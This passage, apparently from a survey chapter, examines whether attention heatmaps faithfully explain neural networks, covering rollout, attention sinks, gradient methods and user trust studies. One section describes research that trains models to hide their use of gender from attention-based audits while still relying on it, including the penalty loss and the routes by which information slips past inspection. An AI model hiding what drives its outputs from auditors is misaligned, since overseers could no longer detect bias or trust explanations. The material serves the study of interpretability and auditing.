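Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. For $n$ vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.07 for a review of 179 words. On IMDB film reviews, the LSTM's hidden states had a conicity of 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. Across all the datasets, the conicity of the LSTM's hidden states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77.

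The hidden states occupy a narrow cone, and any weighted average of them lies within it. On several datasets, shuffling the weights hardly changed the predictions, as Jain and Wallace had found. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that a hidden state at a punctuation mark can summarise the whole text. It would then be reasonable for the model to give that state a large weight, but highlighting the punctuation mark would be useless to a reader. To address this, they train the network to keep its hidden states apart.

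Similarity probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments. The hockey-or-baseball posts fit this explanation well, with a conicity of 0.77 and a correlation between attention and gradients of about 0.1. But the bAbI task with two supporting sentences had a correlation of only 0.17 despite having one of the lowest conicities, 0.48. This comparison is rough because the two teams used somewhat different encoders.

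In transformers, the mixing of input tokens increases with each layer. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden state in BERT responds to small changes in each input token, and converted the responses into percentage shares. The median share of the token at the same position as the hidden state fell from 30.6 per cent after the first layer to 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. In 30 per cent of cases in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the token at the same position.

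In their other experiment, however, they trained a linear function to recover the original token from its hidden state, and it succeeded for 93 per cent of tokens in the last layer. The token "film" can therefore still be identified from the hidden state labelled "film", although most of what influences that state comes from elsewhere. The heatmap label correctly names the position, but it is misleading as a description of what the hidden state contains.

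The same problem arises with images, and with methods that don't use attention weights. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study maps made by decoding each image region's hidden state separately to see how strongly it favours a generated word. Because the regions have exchanged information, the maps tend to break into fragments. Liang and colleagues combine maps from several resized or padded versions of the picture and subtract a pattern attributable to earlier words. With Qwen2-VL-2B, this raised a score for the maps' overlap with the described objects from 39.10 to 44.45.

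### Attention rollout and attention flow

If a hidden state in layer six is a mixture of tokens, one can try to calculate the mixture from the attention weights of the layers below. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to do this.

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It must also account for the residual connection, which adds a position's old hidden state to the output of the attention step. If $V_l$ holds the hidden states entering layer $l$ and $W$ holds its attention weights, averaged over heads, then in a simplified layer

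$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves every position unchanged. Rollout divides $W + I$ by two so that each row sums to one again, which gives $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$ for each layer, and then multiplies these matrices together.

Suppose a text has two tokens and the network has two layers. The first row of each matrix holds the weights that the first token's query assigns, and the second row those of the second token:

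$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the product is

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 & 0.275 \\ 0.235 & 0.765 \end{pmatrix}$$

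A heatmap of the second layer would show the second token attending to the first with a weight of 0.1. Rollout gives 0.235 by summing over paths, a calculation that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also sets out. The path through the first token's hidden state contributes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The other path contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, because the second token had already picked up information about the first in the layer below, which the second layer's weights alone cannot show.

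Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each number as the capacity of a pipe. It calculates the most that could flow from a hidden state at the top to a given input token if no pipe exceeds its capacity and whatever enters a position also leaves it. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) formally defines this as a maximum-flow problem from graph theory. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From the second token at the top, the two paths to the first input token carry 0.05 and 0.2, for a total of 0.25, and the two paths to the second input token carry 0.05 and 0.8, for a total of 0.85. These totals sum to 1.1 because the method calculates each flow separately. Flow is also much slower to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

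They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The table gives the average rank correlation between the final layer's scores and two importance measures. They also tested the methods on DistilBERT, using sentences from film reviews.

| | Verb model, occlusion | Verb model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
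| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb model is large for occlusion and moderate for gradients. All three methods did badly on DistilBERT, which is closer to the models people use. That test used only 100 sentences.

Another result from the verb model raises doubts about rollout's identity matrix. In the first layer, where nothing has mixed yet, raw attention had a correlation of 0.69 with occlusion, almost as high as rollout's final figure, while rollout's correlation was 0.32. The two differ there only in the residual term, so adding it made the ranking worse. Rollout assumes that exactly half of every hidden state comes through the residual connection, and no measurement supports that number. It also ignores the size of the values, so it has the problem that Kobayashi and colleagues identified.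 *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) addresses part of this by letting quantities other than raw attention weights set the capacities.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a very large weight but contributes little information. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads.

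Xiao and colleagues discovered the effect while trying to save memory. They had Llama-2-13B read a book of 65,000 tokens while storing keys and values for only the latest 1,024. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, it was only slightly higher, at 5.60.

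The model therefore needs some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly matters. This complicates removal tests as well as heatmaps. Deleting the stored keys and values of the opening tokens does have a large effect, so a removal test would rate those tokens as extremely important. But the effect arises because softmax divides by a sum that the sink dominates. If a sink with 80 per cent of the weight is removed, every other weight becomes five times as large, which never happened in training.

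Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. A head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are suitable because all later tokens can attend to them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to a special token marking the beginning of the text. That token's value vector has the smallest norm of those plotted, so attending to it leaves the hidden state almost unchanged.

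Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable on a task where the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero at every other position. A head can't output zero by shrinking the values of ordinary tokens, because it needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. An accurate model with a single softmax layer must therefore put nearly all its weight on the starting token at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one.

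Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also arise because they limit how much attention layers mix information between positions. After many layers of mixing, the hidden states may become too similar to be useful, and a sink slows this down by keeping heads inactive. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word of a prompt spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the starting token. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 per cent of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 73 per cent in the model with 70 billion and 78 per cent in the model with 405 billion. However, these are only three models, and they differ in more than size. The evidence on text length is better because Barbero and colleagues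 trained small models that differed only in the length of their training texts, and those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks.

These accounts explain why sinks are useful, but not how a model produces them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's treatment of the position signal, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or relocated the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a fixed token inserted into every training text takes over as the sink if it is near the start, but not if it is more than about 16 tokens in.

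Not all researchers agree that sinks carry no information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work in which the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the text the model generates. If this is right, a large weight on the first token may sometimes be informative about the input as a whole, rather than about that token.

Sinks can also distort the corrections for mixing. Suppose that in a language model with 12 layers, every later token gives 80 per cent of its attention to the first token. Rollout averages the attention weights with the identity, which reduces that share to 40 per cent in each layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so the share it receives stays there. After 12 layers, rollout assigns only $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2 per cent, of any later token's total to the rest of the text. Abnar and Zuidema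 warned that both their methods favour early tokens in such models, and advised correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to. That correction would not remove a sink, because a sink gets far more attention than it would just from being visible to many tokens.

A simpler remedy is to leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. If the starting token has a weight of 0.80 and "boring", "slow" and "film" have 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02, rescaling gives the three words 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The result looks like an ordinary heatmap even though the head was mostly inactive. Anyone who rescales the weights should therefore also check how much the head added to the hidden state, which can be measured by the norm.

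Averages over many texts can be distorted too. Dangal and Shakya found that attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B was 87 per cent lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at 5. At 100 tokens, it was almost four times the level at 5, but they excluded this measurement because their sampling procedure sometimes placed the start of the text at that distance, which caused the jump.

### Combinatorial shortcuts

Attention weights can also carry information themselves. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) calls this a combinatorial shortcut and considers it a root cause of misleading weights.

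Bibal and colleagues illustrate this with meaningless tokens, such as A, B and C, added to every review in a collection. Because the tokens are always present, they give a classifier no information. But the attention layer has access to the hidden states of the whole text, so it can learn to put its weight on A when the review is good and on B when it is bad. The rest of the network can then learn that A means "positive". The vector for A ends up resembling the vector for "good", and a heatmap highlights A even though the token has no bearing on whether the review is good.

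In a sense, that heatmap would be accurate, because the output layer did use A, and deleting A would change the prediction. But the heatmap would not show why the model attended to A rather than B in this review. That depends on the words that determined the attention scores. An explanation would have to trace the scores back to those words, as Kamath and colleagues later did for a large language model.

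Shortcuts also weaken some of the evidence in favour of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a simple classifier does better when it uses fixed attention weights from a trained BiLSTM. Some of that benefit could come from the pattern of the weights, which may reveal the review's verdict because the BiLSTM computed them after processing the whole review. The classifier mostly did poorly with their adversarial weights, so not every pattern reveals the verdict.

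*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* uses purpose-built experiments to demonstrate the shortcuts and proposes two methods that reduce them. The experiments show that the shortcuts exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary classifiers.

### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

In a transformer, even a perfect account of the attention steps would be incomplete, because a residual connection adds each step's output to the existing hidden state. If a component of the hidden state was 10 and the attention step adds 0.71, the new value is 10.71. A heatmap of that step explains less than 7 per cent of the new value, and the word shaded darkest may have contributed most to a very small change.

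The feed-forward network that follows contains no attention weights. It works on each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other words, but it can change the effect of the information already collected. Suppose one of its units outputs only the part of its input above 1, and two words each contribute 0.7. Their total is 1.4, so the unit outputs 0.4. Deleting either word reduces the output to zero. Dividing the credit into shares that sum to one cannot show that both words are necessary.

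Feed-forward layers may also supply content of their own. Dangal and Shakya cite work by Meng and colleagues that located factual associations in GPT models mainly in these layers. When a model completes "The capital of France is", attention may carry information from "capital" and "France" to the last position, while a feed-forward layer provides "Paris". A heatmap of the attention weights can show that transfer but not the feed-forward layer's contribution.

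### Gradients, relevance and learned combinations

Several methods try to correct for more than one of these causes at once by working back from the output. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined attention weights with gradients. For each layer, they multiplied a relevance score for every attention weight by the gradient of a chosen class with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and averaged over the heads:

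$$\bar A = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A_h \odot R_h\big)^{+}$$

$R_h$ holds the relevance scores of head $h$, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign removes negative numbers. The method then multiplies the matrices of successive layers, as in rollout. A simpler variant uses the attention weights in place of $R_h$.

For "boring slow film", the gradient of the total with respect to each weight is the word's value. The simpler variant multiplies the two and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "boring", 0.73 for "slow" and 0 for "film". It correctly puts "slow" first, and unlike raw attention it can give different results for different classes. However, removing negative numbers hides evidence against the chosen class. In tests on images, the maps of Chefer, Gur and Wolf matched the outlines of objects better than raw attention or rollout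 did.

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 as an extension of an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the score of one output and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance", dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. The attention step multiplies weights by values, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The weights' half continues through softmax to the queries and keys, so words that influenced where the model attended can also receive relevance. In the case of a shortcut, some would reach the words that made the model choose A. AttnLRP also passes relevance through residual connections and feed-forward layers. Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than the alternatives they tested on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. It takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

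Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took a different approach in 2025. They kept the raw attention weights but learned how much to trust each head:

$$s_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, \alpha_j^{(h)}$$

Here $\alpha_j^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient for that head. The researchers set the coefficients by removing parts of many texts, recording how the model's output changed, and fitting the scores to those changes. How much each head counts therefore depends on the model's behaviour rather than on an arbitrary choice. In the earlier example of two heads, a plain average put "slow" first. Coefficients of 0.9 for the head that favoured "boring" and 0.1 for the other give scores of 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, which put "boring" first. The method performed about as well as approaches that remove many parts of each new text, and it needed much less computation once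 it had learned the coefficients.

This success suggests that attention weights contain a lot of information about influence, but that no fixed rule for averaging them extracts it. It also fits Sun, Atanasova and colleagues' finding that the choice of head accounted for most of the difference between poor and good attention heatmaps. However, the learned scores predict what removal would do, so any flaws in the removal tests that supplied the data also affect the scores.

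All of these corrections need something beyond the displayed weights:

| Correction | Additional requirements |
|---|---|
| Norms | The values and the head's output matrix |
| Effective attention | The same, plus a projection for every text |
| Rollout | The weights of all lower layers and an assumed share for the residual connection |
| Flow | The same, plus a maximum-flow calculation for each pair of positions |
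| Gradient-weighted attention | A backward pass for each output of interest |
| AttnLRP | A backward pass with special rules for each type of layer |
| Learned combination of heads | Many runs on altered texts, before first use |

Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout and flow as post hoc methods, and the other methods are post hoc too. The norm comes closest to an intrinsic explanation because it measures vectors that enter directly into the head's output, although the model never computes their lengths. The methods that need a backward pass take at least as much compute as plain gradients, so they are worth using only if they are more faithful.

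## What people infer from attention heatmaps

Most people who look at an attention heatmap see only shaded words or image regions. They do not have the value vectors, lower layers or gradients needed to correct raw weights, so they judge the shading by what they already know. If "boring" is heavily shaded in a negative review, they will probably find the heatmap convincing, because "boring" is a good reason to call a review negative. The heatmap could look the same if the network had relied on a lightly shaded word with a very long value vector. A heatmap can therefore be plausible, meaning convincing to people, without being faithful to what caused the output.

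Readers may also wrongly conclude that the model ignored a word because the heatmap doesn't highlight it. For example, they may miss gender bias in a model that screens job applicants because the word "she" isn't highlighted.

### Human ratings of highlighted words

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues used human annotators to test plausibility on two tasks, classifying IMDB film reviews and answering questions about the artificial bAbI stories. For each task, they mixed 100 samples that had the trained attention weights with 100 in which they had shuffled the weights among the words. Annotators then judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the model's prediction.

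| Task | Weights | Top words judged relevant, % | Prediction correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Trained | 84 | 91 |
| IMDB | Shuffled | 12 | 84 |
| bAbI | Trained | 98.5 | 98 |
| bAbI | Shuffled | 22 | 24 |

The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that trained attention is plausible on both tasks.

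On IMDB, however, shuffling the weights sharply lowered annotators' ratings of the heatmaps but hardly affected the predictions. In 74.5 per cent of the shuffled samples, the model was right although annotators found its top-weighted words irrelevant. On bAbI, shuffling lowered both the ratings and the accuracy. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of task. Annotators rated the trained weights highly on both datasets, so those ratings could not have shown which model depended on its attention.

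The annotators couldn't see how the model reached its prediction, so in practice they judged whether the words suited the task. In one review, the writer calls a film great and then regrets that it isn't out on home video. The largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad", so a reader could use the heatmap to justify either a positive or a negative prediction. The model misclassified 9 per cent of the IMDB samples with trained weights, and the annotators still found the top words relevant in half of those cases. That is only a handful of reviews, but it suggests that people can't reliably spot a wrong prediction by checking whether the heatmap looks sensible.

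### Human highlighting and eye movements

Researchers can also test directly whether a model's attention weights resemble people's reasons by having people make their own heatmaps and comparing these with the model's. In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020), Sen and colleagues had crowd workers classify Yelp reviews and mark the words they relied on. The researchers then compared these selections with attention weights by word overlap, part of speech and sentiment.

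Eye tracking records where readers look without asking them to report their reasons. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), Sood, Tannert and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 23 people who read short film plots and answered questions about them. Each plot had 200 to 250 words. They turned the time spent on each word into a distribution over the plot's words, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's attention differed from it.

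They did this for 32 plots and three kinds of network: LSTMs, convolutional networks and XLNet, a pre-trained transformer. For each kind, they took the nine best models and correlated the divergence on each plot with the number of those models that answered the plot's question correctly. A negative correlation means models did better where their attention was more like human reading.

| Network | Accuracy, % | Correlation of divergence with correct answers |
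|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4 | −0.73 |
| Convolutional | 82.6 | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0 | −0.16 (not significant) |

The most accurate network showed no clear link between human-like attention and correct answers, and its attention was less similar to human reading than the LSTMs' attention. Sood and colleagues conclude that researchers should not force every type of model to imitate human attention.

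The contrast may be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers chose half of the plots because most LSTMs and convolutional networks failed on them, and the other half because most succeeded. This probably strengthened the first two correlations. XLNet answered nearly all the questions correctly, so its number of correct answers could not vary much with anything else. The researchers also took XLNet's weights from the last layer only.

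Eye movements are an imperfect standard because a long look may mean that a word is difficult rather than important. Readers look longer at rare words and at the ends of sentences, where they draw inferences. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) nevertheless reports that additive attention in a sentiment classifier focuses on important words, as human readers do.

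Agreement between a heatmap and the words people consider important shows that training has moved the attention weights towards words that carry information about the task, but not that the output depends on those words. Choosing between explanation methods by this agreement can also hide a model's flaws. If a classifier relies on exclamation marks, for example, a faithful heatmap would highlight them, and a researcher who prefers human-like heatmaps would discard it.

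### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately produced convincing but misleading heatmaps. Other researchers had used the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check models that predict people's occupations for bias. Pruthi and colleagues asked whether a developer could make such a model look unbiased while it still used gender.

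They first list the forbidden words and mark them in a vector $m$, which is 1 for each forbidden word and 0 for the rest. The product $\alpha^\top m$ is then the total attention on forbidden words. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 if half of the attention falls on forbidden words and 0.01 if 1% does. The ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$ still rewards correct predictions, so the total loss is lowest when the model keeps using the forbidden words without attending to them.

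The researchers' main task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. They removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so that gender helped predict the occupation. In the second task, the model had to identify the gender of a person in a Wikipedia biography, and gendered pronouns alone determined the correct label. The third task was to classify film-review sentences, each joined to a random Wikipedia sentence, and the whole review sentence was forbidden.

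Values in the table are percentages, and the penalty uses $\lambda = 0.1$. "Attention" is the average share of attention on forbidden words, also averaged over heads for BERT.

| Task and model | Accuracy without forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Attention | With penalty: accuracy | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
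| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | below 0.01 |

In the occupation task, the BiLSTM's attention to gendered words fell from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model trained without those words reached only 93.3 per cent, so the manipulated model must still have been using them. The accuracy gap between the two models is small in this task but very large in the other two. In the sentiment task, BERT trained with the penalty put almost all of its attention on a random Wikipedia sentence and still classified 90.9 per cent of the film reviews correctly. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on this task, possibly because it has too few parameters to satisfy both parts of the loss.

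An auditor might inspect BERT's heads one by one instead of averaging them, so Pruthi and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that targets whichever head attends most to the forbidden words. In the occupation task, the highest attention any head gave those words fell from 99.7 per cent to below 0.001 per cent, and accuracy went from 97.2 to 97.1 per cent.

They then showed heatmaps from the BiLSTMs to three graduate students who didn't know about the work. Each student saw 50 biographies with ordinary attention, 50 with the manipulated attention and 50 from an adversarial model of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained. For each biography, the students said whether gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 whether the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

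| Heatmap | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' manipulation | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96 per cent accurate and relied on gender, but the attention weights of the adversary and the manipulated model didn't show this. The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students didn't trust it. The manipulated model moved its attention to words such as "medicine", which are relevant to the prediction and so make a believable explanation.

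Only three students took part, although they agreed almost perfectly. They were also told that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, so the experiment tested what people conclude if they accept that description. This is a fair test because people who display heatmaps often describe them that way.

### How the information gets through

Before the attention step, the BiLSTM can copy information, such as the gender from "Ms.", into the hidden states of nearby words, and the model can then attend to those instead. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues set the manipulated gender classifier's attention to all forbidden words to exactly zero. It still classified more than 99 per cent of the biographies correctly.

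A simpler model applies attention directly to word vectors, so it can't move information between words. With $\lambda = 1$, its attention to pronouns dropped from 99.2 to 0.8 per cent, while its accuracy only fell from 100 to 99.2 per cent. The model still relied on the remaining attention, since its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to zero. A word that gets 0.8 per cent of the weight instead of 99.2 needs a vector 124 times as long to make the same contribution, and the pronouns' vectors did grow considerably during training. Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based measure should detect this, since it multiplies each weight by the length of the vector. It would not detect the BiLSTM's workaround, because there the vector of a permitted word carries the forbidden information.

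Networks can also learn to solve a task with almost no attention on the relevant symbols. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to reverse a sequence of symbols while penalising attention to the symbol that each output should copy. Attention to the correct symbols fell from 94.1 to 0.01 per cent, but accuracy dropped only from 100 to 99.8 per cent. On such tasks, some networks attended one or two positions away from the correct symbol, and others put all their attention on the first hidden state. The solution a network learned depended on the random seed.

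Most developers don't train their models to deceive, but these results matter for their models too, because ordinary recurrent networks and transformers also mix information between positions and have vectors of varying length. The penalty encouraged the models to exploit routes that already exist. A large weight on "she" gives an auditor good reason to investigate, but a small weight doesn't show that the model ignores the word. Replacing "she" with "he" and checking whether the prediction changes is a safer test.

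### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Experts who read medical images face the same problem. The radiologists surveyed in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defined explainability as a model's ability to focus on clinically relevant features and to generate explanations such as heatmaps. A heatmap with a bright patch over the heart shows that focus only if the model used that part of the image, but it seems to show it either way.

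In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this on vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Their main model was MedGemma-4B, in its base and fine-tuned versions. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose one. To draw the heatmaps, they took the attention from the last text token to the image and averaged it over all the heads in a range of middle layers.

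One test compared the heatmaps with radiologists' markings on 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset, which have boxes around the findings, and 643 samples from CheXlocalize, which have masks that outline each finding pixel by pixel. On PadChest, the base MedGemma's attention covered the radiologists' boxes less well (0.037) than the same boxes moved elsewhere (0.042) or boxes placed at random (0.048 and 0.052). On CheXlocalize, no vision-language heatmap had more than 22 per cent of its brightness inside the mask.

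A model might have good reasons to use areas that radiologists didn't mark, so the other test measured what the model used. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each PadChest image into 16 by 16 patches, covered each of the 256 patches in turn with grey, and recorded how far this weakened the model's preference for its answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the effects and the attention weights. (For Qwen3-VL, they used an 8 by 8 grid to save memory.)

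| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The negative correlations are statistically reliable but weak, so a patch's brightness was almost no guide to whether it mattered. They do not show that the models consistently attended to the wrong places. On a third dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at about 0.06.

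LLaVA-RAD looks like an exception because its correlation is positive, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore read the correlation as agreement between two signals that are both close to zero. The mere existence of a heatmap is misleading here, because softmax has to distribute the attention somewhere, and the software can then draw a heatmap over an X-ray that had practically no influence on the answer.

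Methods other than raw attention have this problem too. The next table compares six methods with the size of each patch's effect, whether covering the patch weakened or strengthened the answer, so its figures for raw attention differ from those above.

| Method | MedGemma, base | MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.238 |
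| Gradient × attention | −0.243 | −0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.281 |
| Winsor-CAM (related to Grad-CAM) | −0.059 | +0.040 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the image) | +0.010 | +0.009 |

Switching from attention to another saliency method would not have helped a radiologist here. Even the results of RISE, which also works by hiding parts of the image, don't match those of the patch test. Its maps were almost uniform because random masking barely changed the models' outputs. The effects of single patches may also be small, which would make the patch test a rather noisy standard.

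As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to DenseNet121 and ResNet50, two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Both models' heatmaps matched the radiologists' masks much better than shuffled heatmaps did, on every measure. This shows that the images and masks could be used to detect a well-placed heatmap.

The control is not decisive, however. One classifier had 20.9 per cent of its heatmap inside the masks, about the same as MedGemma's best raw-attention result of 21.4 per cent. The correlations with patch occlusion cover only the vision-language models, so there is no classifier figure to compare with −0.098. Because the heatmaps average over many heads, the audit does not show whether any single head marks the right region, as Sun, Atanasova and colleagues found for text.

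### Trust and decisions

User studies of real attention weights are rare. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study. The interface showed a label predicted by XLNet and highlighted words in the abstract by their attention weight in the last layer, averaged over heads. The experts rated how helpful the highlighting and the model's predicted probability had been, from 1 to 5.

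Participants rated the probability above 4 on average and the highlighting mostly between 1.5 and 2.6. The display style made a clear difference. For systematic reviews, shaded backgrounds scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, although people can compare bar lengths more precisely. The ratings therefore partly measured the display rather than the weights.

Shaded backgrounds also had the lowest score for mental effort, 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text. But the experts felt they performed best with plain text and found it least frustrating. These differences are tentative because the study had only five participants. Carvallo and colleagues report how helpful the experts found the highlighting, but not whether it made their labels more accurate.

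In a larger study, people liked highlighted text much better. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven kinds of explanation. A heatmap over the words of a biography, used to explain a model's job prediction, scored highest for perceived understanding (4.26 out of 5) and trust in the prediction (4.18). The paper calls it a feature-attribution heatmap and doesn't specify that it shows attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues had misled their students with a very similar display, so the trust people reported here could be misplaced.

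Adding a text written by a language model raised perceived understanding by another 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether participants really understood the models better or whether the predictions deserved more trust. Some of the added text promoted the method. Next to a heatmap of a circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent.

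That figure comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, and it is evidence that heatmaps can improve decisions. An inspector can look at the bright spot and check whether a part is missing, so the heatmap is useful even if it is a poor account of the model's reasoning. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and higher trust in 24 of 33 assessments. These studies cover many kinds of explanation, and in some of them the doctors may have benefited from the model's diagnosis, not from the explanation.

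More trust is an improvement only if people trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured this by asking 180 people to predict when an image classifier would succeed or fail. People who had seen heatmaps did no better than people who had seen no explanation. People predicted better after seeing explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to change for a different answer. Despite the title, the study tested Grad-CAM, LIME and three similar methods on a network without attention weights, so it is evidence about heatmaps in general.

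Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found signs of misplaced trust. They gave 136 people answers from an AI that was wrong half the time, with different kinds of explanation or none. Participants who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to do worse at the task. Trust would have done less harm if the AI had been more accurate. Participants rated heatmaps made by people as more helpful than heatmaps from integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients got the lowest ratings, but the group that saw them performed best on average, although the differences in performance between groups were not significant.

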